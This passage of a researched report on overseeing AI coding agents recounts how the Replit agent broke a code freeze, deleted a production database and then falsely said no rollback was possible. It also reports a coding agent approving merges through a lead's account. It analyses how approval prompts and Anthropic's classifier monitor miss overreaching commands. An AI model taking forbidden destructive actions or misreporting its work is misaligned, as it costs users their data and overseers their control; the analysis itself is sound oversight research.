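The new rule helps more if the colleague reviews the specific change, because she may notice that it deletes the environment. If she only approves an hour of access, the agent can still choose its method after she has agreed.

### An instruction is not a limit

A staging copy lets an agent experiment without risk to customers' data only if the agent cannot reach production from there. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. He learned that the agent could reach production. Replit then used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr admits in *Replit's New Release Address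 Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* that it had never imagined this setup.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts that by the eighth day Lemkin was already trying to prevent unrequested changes and invented data. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent had standing instructions in a file to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After queries came back empty, the agent nevertheless ran a command that changed the live database. Lemkin discovered on the ninth day that it had wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

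The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he got the data back. According to heise, he later played down the loss, saying that the app was a demo, although it held real data, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* considered the affair overblown and criticised him for believing the agent about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. A better-informed user would have recovered the data sooner, but the agent could still have deleted it.

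Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command, because the agent wrote it when Lemkin asked it to explain itself and had also made the false statement about the rollback.

The freeze existed only as an instruction. A model's next action depends on all the text it is given, including the task, the code and the results of earlier commands, and an instruction in a prompt is one part of that text. It makes a forbidden action less likely, and repeating it in capitals may help further. Suppose an agent breaks a freeze once in every 1,000 times that it would have changed something without one. If this situation arises 50 times a day, the team can expect a breach about every 20 days.

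An enforced limit works outside the model. If the agent's credential does not allow writing to the production database, the database rejects any write command, regardless of the text in the model's context. Instructions are useful for preferences that permissions cannot express, such as keeping a change small, but they are a poor safeguard for a customer database.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He added that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically (his post is reproduced in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*, 2025). On 1 August Replit (2025) gave the agent access to the product's documentation, which should help it answer questions about rollback correctly. It also redesigned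 the database screen so that users could tell the two databases apart more easily.

Separating the databases gives the strongest protection of these changes, because it does not depend on what the agent or the user knows. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent's sessions and the published app connect to separate databases. To look at live data, the agent reads a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. With this separation, the command that wiped Lemkin's records would have reached only a development database.

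The agent's work can still affect production when a user publishes an app, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database, including deleted columns and tables, to the live one. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy of production, and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the data in it, so keeping that data depends on the user reading the prompt.

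Some apps also use a database from another supplier and store its address among the project's secrets. The restriction Replit describes covers the production database that Replit manages, so the owners of these apps should check separately what the agent can do to the external database.

None of this enforces a code freeze. Masad promised a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, and said all such platforms had this problem. A team that controls its own repository can more simply withdraw the agent's write access to the shared code until the freeze ends.

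### Why people approve almost everything

Permissions alone cannot settle every case, because some actions, such as deploying a fix, are harmless one day and disastrous another. The usual safeguard for these is an approval prompt, and Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. In December, then, someone had either changed that setting or approved what the agent did. It is not clear from the public accounts which of these happened.

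According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A developer might face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. If reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds, reading 100 takes 50 minutes. Most of the commands are probably routine, such as running the tests, so a developer who approves every prompt without reading it saves that time and nearly always gets the same result.

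*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August 2026. As with merged changes, a high approval rate does not by itself prove overreliance. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. They may reject one because they prefer a different design, even if they haven't spotted any danger.

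Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

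The testers worked in a test environment and had no code or customers of their own to lose, so an engineer looking at her own production database may well be more careful. Part of the decline might also come from differences between testers, since those who click through quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Even so, a safeguard that misses most of the obviously dangerous commands in a test is weak, and there is little reason to expect it to do better with subtle ones.

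Many users remove the prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. In practice, the second kind of rule also permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or connect to a database. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

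Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. By a user's 750th session, more than 40% of sessions use it, about double the share for new users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. The Decoder is more skeptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

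About 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. This is mostly ordinary steering, so it is not strong evidence that someone would notice a destructive command in the few seconds before it runs.

### The case for automatic approval

If people approve almost everything, an automatic check may work better than asking them. Anthropic introduced one called auto mode in March 2026 and announced that it would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at that stage.

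Anthropic says its auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code within the project without asking, since the team can review those edits through version control. Most riskier actions, including many shell commands, go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks them. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system consults the user.

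The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the tester experiment, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have caught 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone, and let 110 through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and one engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding and switches back to manual approval when the work affects other teams. If others do the same, the manual sessions contain more of the risky work and would look worse even if both methods were equally safe.

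Auto mode did less well on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

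The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which is an advantage because people tend to switch off a check that keeps interrupting them. Its effect on prompt injection is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested three Claude models in auto mode and that none of its attacks succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so this test reveals little about how much protection auto mode adds.

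Anthropic sells the product and produced most of these figures itself. The figures are good reason to prefer auto mode to prompts that nobody reads, or to no checks at all. But the classifier is not an enforced limit. Although it works outside the agent, it is still a model making a judgement, so it is much less dependable than a credential that lacks permission to delete a database.

### Which actions should wait for a person

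*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anything safer. The tester experiment supports that view. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If people miss six dangerous commands in seven, relying on them to review those changes seems odd unless they do better when prompts are rare.

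Approval prompts could be rare. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held for the online shop's agent, 500 actions a day would lead to about four prompts. The estimate is rough because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand. The shop would also need its own list of actions that require approval, which would include deleting data, issuing refunds and changing permissions, but not running tests or editing a branch. Reversible actions that could affect every customer before anyone undid them belong on the list too.

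The shop also has to enforce the list. A line in the prompt telling the agent to ask before it deletes data is an instruction the agent can fail to follow, like Lemkin's freeze. SaaStr recommends explicit, temporary authorisation for any access to production. In practice, the agent's normal credential would not permit deletion, and a person would grant that permission for one specific action at a time.

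The person approving also needs enough information to judge the request, and a bare command gives her little if she is busy. A better prompt would include which database the command affects, how many customer records it would remove and whether a recent backup exists. Replit goes further and lets users try a change on an isolated copy of production before they approve it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands one after another in a project that was not theirs, so their results are a poor guide to how well an engineer would handle four such decisions a day about her own systems.

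## What experiments show about developers missing an agent's mistakes

Developers who accept an agent's code have to judge a whole function or more, often after the automated tests have passed, whereas an approval prompt covers only one command. Researchers measure how well developers do this by planting faults in code and counting how many people catch them. To tell whether the agent made anyone less careful, they also need a comparison group.

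### Faults that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. Most described themselves as intermediate programmers, six as beginners and seven as advanced. In each task, the participant had the agent write a function, got it to pass hidden automated checks, and submitted it once satisfied. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

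Each participant completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with a visible defect that failed the checks and was flagged in a comment. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. Their confidence stayed nearly the same across defects, even though the resolution rate varied widely.

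| What the function did | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Listed who attended each class | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Found each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Built a waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
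| Merged duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Totalled members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The 39% therefore applies only to these six defects and should not be used as a general miss rate. If all six had been as easy to spot as the missing refunds, participants would have missed fewer of them.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who found the defect were barely more confident, so a manager will learn very little by asking developers whether they are sure.

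Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they misread it in five of those. The billing task shows why the choice of test matters. Testing a cancelled charge doesn't reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund does, because the balance should be zero and isn't. One participant who had run the test cases and the checks explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

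Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time came from fixing the defect once they had found it, so the difference doesn't show that slowing down would help.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups were tiny. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success. If that holds more widely, the experienced Claude Code users who let the agent run without approving each action may be no better than newcomers at spotting its mistakes.

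Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each participant's own ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught. Again, finding the defect may itself have led them to think they had checked carefully.

### Does a visible failure wake people up?

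Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert for a while and that one success may be enough to relax them again.

This result would be important if it held up, but the 9.1% comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The pattern is also odd, because participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible one. If alertness merely wore off, the rate should have returned to about that level instead of dropping far below it. A success after a failure may be especially reassuring, or those six people may have done badly for other reasons. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

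A more basic limit is that the experiment had no comparison group that wrote these functions without an agent, or that reviewed the same code believing a colleague had written it. In their own code, programmers also make boundary mistakes like the one that merged back-to-back classes. The experiment therefore shows that people missed 43 errors, but not that using an agent caused them to. Giving the same six functions to another 36 programmers as a colleague's work would partly test whether it did.

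### Checking a short statement instead of the code

If code is hard to check, developers might do better checking assertions, which are shorter. An assertion is a line stating what must be true when a function finishes, for example that the list it returns is in order. Some researchers hope developers will be able to check a model's assertions and then let the computer test the code against them.

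*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For one function that returns the items two lists have in common, 92% recognised the correct assertion and 10% spotted the flaw in the incorrect one.

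Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards accepting. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI system has written, or that it may be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. Only the first explanation would be automation bias. To tell which is right, researchers would need to show people the same assertions presented as human work.

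Participants took an average of 123 seconds to spot an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. They did not have to repair anything, so these times are better evidence than those in *Looks Fine to Me* that finding a fault takes longer than missing it.

Plain-English explanations did not help participants, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Participants were less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones, and more confident with incomplete explanations than with none. Agents usually submit a written summary with their code, and a summary that omits one condition could have the same effect on a reviewer.

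Neither programming experience nor use of AI tools predicted accuracy, whereas skill had an effect among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. The tasks and measures of skill differed, so it is unclear whether senior reviewers will catch more mistakes.

### Does an AI label make reviewers careless?

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, compared how practitioners read the same code with and without an AI label, a kind of comparison that the experiments above lack. They showed 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations four Python files presented as pull requests. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, and an eye tracker recorded how all of them read it.

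Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the AI label. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) to the time spent on a 25-line passage but made little difference for very short ones. Many participants said they had read the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but the distance their eyes jumped between points, which is shorter when people read closely, did not change.

This is evidence against the idea that developers relax as soon as they know a machine wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. Khojah and colleagues also planted faults in their own files, but chose not to measure how many people found them. Some of the extra time may reflect curiosity, since the label was highlighted and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their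 review.

The researchers provided the files without tests because they wanted to study how people read code. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers who believed a patch was machine-generated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. A reviewer may well distrust an agent's code and still accept it because the tests passed, which an experiment without tests cannot detect.

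In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of the developers gave AI-authored pull requests a lower initial trust rating than human ones. Experience in development or code review did not predict the size of the gap. But Skitka's flight-simulator participants also underestimated their automated aid and still made errors by following it, so saying they distrust an agent may not protect developers from its mistakes.

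A small experiment at Saarland University in Germany, however, found that students working with GitHub Copilot were more likely than those working in human pairs to accept suggestions without examining them, on the assumption that the code would work. *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 19 students with programming experience developed algorithms and fitted them into a shared project. Twelve worked in human pairs and seven with Copilot. The human partners asked each other more critical questions and talked about a wider range of topics. Sven Apel, the professor who led the work, attributes the difference to complacency.

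Seven people is a very small sample, and a student working alone with Copilot may have had doubts but no partner to voice them to. Accepting more suggestions unexamined also does not necessarily mean accepting more wrong ones. Still, the result need not contradict the eye-tracking study. The practitioners in that study had been asked to review finished code, while the students were trying to get a program working, and people may well be less critical of a suggestion that lets them carry on.

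### Security with and without an assistant

The best-known evidence that assistants harm the code people produce comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which compared participants with and without an assistant on security-related tasks. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 study had 47 participants, a mix of students and professionals, and its assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI coding model.

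This design has a comparison group, but it measures both how often the tool suggests insecure code and how often the developer accepts it. A better tool changes the result even if developers are just as careful as before. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that by 2023 a replication had found a fall in the insecure share of Copilot's suggestions, from about 37% to 27%.

Later experiments gave milder or opposite results. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a linked list, a basic data structure, in C. Mousavi and colleagues report that the AI assistant improved correctness and raised the number of critical security bugs by at most 10%. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), 25 participants produced more secure solutions to the harder problem when they had Copilot, but Copilot had no effect on the easier one.

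Mousavi and colleagues studied 44 professional developers recruited through a freelancing site. Each completed one Java task with Copilot and another without it, and the researchers varied the order and which task was done with Copilot. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to use the OAuth protocol to let an application read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The developers were told that the researchers would assess security.

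On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. But nobody in either condition produced a fully secure solution. On the connection task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify one, as did 19 of 22 without it. None of the 44 checked that the server's name matched its security certificate, which could let an attacker impersonate the server.

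Mousavi and colleagues compared developers who used Copilot with developers who did not. Every solution from the Copilot group was insecure, and few of the developers in that group realised it. Those without Copilot did no better. Because everyone failed with or without the tool, the experiment cannot show whether Copilot makes failure more likely.

Most of the developers also misjudged the security of their own work. They acknowledged that their solution was insecure after 8 of the 44 unaided tasks and 3 of the 44 with Copilot. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' finding about misplaced belief, but it was not statistically significant.

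Few of the developers asked Copilot about security. Five copied a phrase about it from the task description, and only two raised it deliberately. One of the two asked for a security review and received sensible advice about storing access tokens, but finished the task without acting on it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, reports that assistants produce plausible but insecure code unless someone explicitly asks for security.

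### Understanding the code afterwards

Even correct code from an agent may need repair later, which is easier for someone who understands it. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can explain code they have just produced with AI. The 69 participants were mostly students, with eight researchers and 14 professionals. Each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools of their choice and one without AI. The professionals, for example, built a gift-list program and added features to the game Snake. After each task, an OpenAI model generated technical questions about the participant's own code.

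The median participant with AI completed more than twice as much of the task as the median participant without it. The median score on the questions was 87.5% with AI and 100% without, a loss many managers would accept for twice the output. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because participants with AI had usually produced more of the program and so may have faced questions about more of it. Answering questions minutes after writing the code is also much easier than debugging it six months later.

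*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful of the reassuring evidence. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and two phases. In the first, developers added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new developers to extend those solutions without AI help. If AI-assisted code were harder to maintain, the new developers should have struggled more with it.

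Developers who inherited AI-assisted code were slightly faster, and the resulting code scored slightly higher on an automated measure of quality, but neither difference was statistically significant overall. Quality was significantly higher when the original author used AI habitually. In the experiment's first phase, AI cut the median time to complete the task by 30.7%.

CodeScene, where Borg works, makes the quality measure, but the timing result does not depend on it. The tools are a bigger limitation, because the experiment took place in late 2024 and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Borg and colleagues say that their results predate coding agents, and they recommend studying "cognitive debt", the understanding that developers fail to build up when they put less thought into writing code. The experiment found no significant difference, but it could also have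 missed a small penalty.

The two experiments are more compatible than their titles suggest. Apparently, other developers can work on AI-assisted code as easily as on any other code, but the person who produced it knows it a little less well than if they had written it by hand. At an online shop, this weaker knowledge might hardly matter for routine changes, since a colleague often makes the next one. It would matter more when checkout fails at night and the team calls the developer who produced the code, expecting her to know how it works.

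*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased developers' workload when they tried to understand code, regardless of the code's size or the developers' experience. The paper's explanation is that developers must still understand the code and must also compare it with what the assistant says about it. A heavier workload does not necessarily mean more errors, but complacency research finds that people monitor automation worst when several tasks compete for their attention.

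*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers, in which using AI while learning lowered later performance without it. Participants who delegated the coding or debugging to the AI scored far below those who stayed mentally engaged. These groups were small, however, and participants chose how to use the tool, so those who delegated may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

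### Remedies tested on individuals

One proposed remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, measures that interrupt quick acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

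Jarmak applies the idea to code review and suggests requiring reviewers to produce their own answer before they see the agent's. At the online shop, a reviewer could work out by hand that a £19.99 item with 15% off should cost £16.99, then open the agent's change to the discount code and run that case. This would target the weakness that Dissanayake and colleagues observed by making her think about the requirement before the agent's plausible solution can influence her. She would still have to pick a revealing example, because a price that rounds correctly whether or not the code is right would not expose a mistake.

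The supporting evidence comes from other kinds of decision. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment with 199 participants in which Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced but did not eliminate overreliance, whereas explanations did not reduce it. Participants tended to find the most effective versions frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If a team imposes this routine on every pull request, people may write a token answer to get past it. Reserving it for critical changes, such as those to payments, seems more sensible.

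Explanations do not reliably reduce overreliance outside software either. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. That may be why explanations did not help in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. Participants took about 94 seconds without an explanation and 115 with an exact one, so the explanation added reading without making the logic easier to check.

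Tests may help more than prose because a test gives a concrete input and result. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a trial of TiCoder, an assistant that uses tests to clarify what the programmer wants, leaving fewer code suggestions to evaluate. Participants reported a significantly lower mental load when evaluating AI-generated code this way. This is promising, but a lower mental load does not prove that they caught more faults, and confident people missed many faults in the experiments above.

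Showing people the defects they missed may help more. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their three solutions. The share of silent defects resolved then rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Participants did extra checking about as often as before, but they recognised the defect more often. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. The study had no group that went without feedback, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice. A team could try this with little effort by planting a few faults in test pull requests and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

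A developer can also ask the assistant for a security review. Mousavi and colleagues added such a request to the end of 38 of their participants' recorded sessions. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption and 42% of the missing server-name checks. It neither corrected nor mentioned several serious OAuth problems. Asking for a review takes very little effort, so it is worth doing, but the code may still be insecure even if the assistant reports no problems.

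### What comes from software and what is borrowed

Experiments give good reason to believe that programmers often accept plausible code that is wrong, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have done so. The finding holds across different tasks, and the participants included professionals. It is much less certain that an AI assistant makes programmers less careful. Perry and colleagues found worse security with an assistant, Mousavi and colleagues found no significant difference, and Khojah and colleagues found that an AI label made people look longer.

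The clearest evidence that automation itself reduces vigilance still comes from Skitka's flight simulator experiment, in which students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without one. That gap may not carry over to code, because programmers miss a great deal even without help, whereas students without the aid rarely missed anything on the simulator's easy-to-read gauges. An agent therefore has less room to make things worse. Medicine also has evidence that software mostly lacks, on skill loss among experienced professionals and on forcing people to think before they accept an answer.

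Applying evidence from aviation to developers could also understate the danger. The agent in *Looks Fine to Me* was wrong on four of six tasks, and an agent that a team trusts with real work should be wrong far less often. Bainbridge expected people to monitor worst when failures are rare, but none of the experiments on programmers followed them through months of work with an agent that was nearly always right.

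## Reviewing code when agents write most of it

A developer at the online shop who gives the rounding fix to an agent may have the code in five minutes instead of an hour, but the colleague who reviews it reads no faster than before. This hardly matters for one change, but when agents write most of a company's code, its engineers must either spend much more of their week reviewing or let more changes through with little or no reading.

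### What review is for

The most obvious reason to review code is to find defects. The shop's reviewer might notice that the rounding fix also alters refunds, which no test covers.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Someone who has read the discount rules closely can fix them while their author is on holiday, and a junior developer learns from a senior colleague's comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, training newcomers and awareness of colleagues' work among the established purposes of review.

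Approval also assigns responsibility, because a second person has agreed to the change, but this only works if a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup where 71 of 263 merges in October 2026 had no approvals except those a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each of these approvals as the lead's own.

An automated reviewer can find some defects, but it cannot give a colleague the understanding she would need to repair the code at night, and nobody can hold it responsible for approving a bad change. A company that replaces human review and judges the replacement only by counting defects may therefore overlook much of what it has lost.

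### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. By April 2026, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

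The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That rise alone does not show that AI caused it, since the company had just told everyone to raise the count. He and colleagues therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in output instead of levels. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she starts using AI, while colleagues whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 22. The design credits AI with four of her six extra pull requests, because the other two would probably have come anyway. "Staggered" means that developers started at different times, so the researchers line each one up on her own starting month. (The actual calculation uses proportional changes.)

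The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption. But if eager developers took up AI and changed how they worked in the same month, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of those other changes.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about double after nine months. The researchers' main estimate is more conservative, at 1.46 times the earlier output for the level of use in April 2026. That estimate is also uncertain, since two stricter versions of the method gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The change tied to the date of the mandate was only about 10%, so the mandate seems to have worked mostly by getting people to adopt the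 tools.

He and colleagues found no sign that developers reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. There is more evidence that people read less of one another's code.

### Where the extra pull requests went

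The company had more developers and they were more productive, so the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and He and colleagues conclude that each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These trends come from one company with no comparison group, so they are less well supported than the output figures, which come from a difference-in-differences design. The company also contributed to the trends when it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the period.

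Much of the remaining human review consisted of approvals without comment. The share of pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but silently approved about twice as many as before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, since a good change may need no comment.

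Unread changes accumulate faster than the percentages suggest. For example, developers who opened 100 pull requests before the mandate might now open 209.

| Human review received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 44 |
| Review without a comment | 50 | 98 |
| None | 11 | 67 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 209 |

Pull requests without human review rise sixfold, from 11 to about 67, although output only doubles. People also review more pull requests, 142 instead of 89, but only about five of the 109 additional pull requests receive a written comment.

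This calculation assumes that the number of active developers stayed constant and that the company-wide review shares hold for the same two points in time as the output figures. With the company's actual growth in volume, 100 pull requests become 310, and about 99 of them get no human review. The calculation also counts every pull request equally. Because pull requests got longer, the amount of unread code probably grew even faster than the number of unreviewed pull requests, unless people skipped mainly the short ones.

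The same figures show how far capacity fell short. If one person reviews each change, then

coverage = (reviewers × changes each one reviews) ÷ all changes.

With 3.1 times the changes and 1.5 times the reviewers, each reviewer would have had to review about 2.1 times as many changes to keep coverage at 89%. Coverage of 68% implies that each reviewed about 1.6 times as many. On this reading, the doubled load was the amount of review needed to maintain coverage, and reviewers completed only part of it.

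An organisation can work out how much review time it needs before it sets a target. Suppose five engineers at the online shop can each spend five hours a week on review, and a careful review takes half an hour. They can review 50 changes a week. If the shop goes from 40 changes a week to 84, it needs another 17 hours of review time each week. Without those hours, either 34 changes go unread or the average review falls to about 18 minutes.

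Developers whose changes got a careful review waited longer for it. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before volume rose, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Completion times across all pull requests recovered, but mainly because fewer of them received written human comments.

### Were the missing reviews needed?

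The company's code did not show the usual signs of decline that dropping necessary reviews should have caused. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers also did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change.

The company may not have needed those reviews. Before the mandate, people already approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and approving a change without thinking about it prevents no faults. If the changes that engineers stopped reviewing were mainly simple, they may have used their time better. Automated review may also have caught some of the faults that people would have found.

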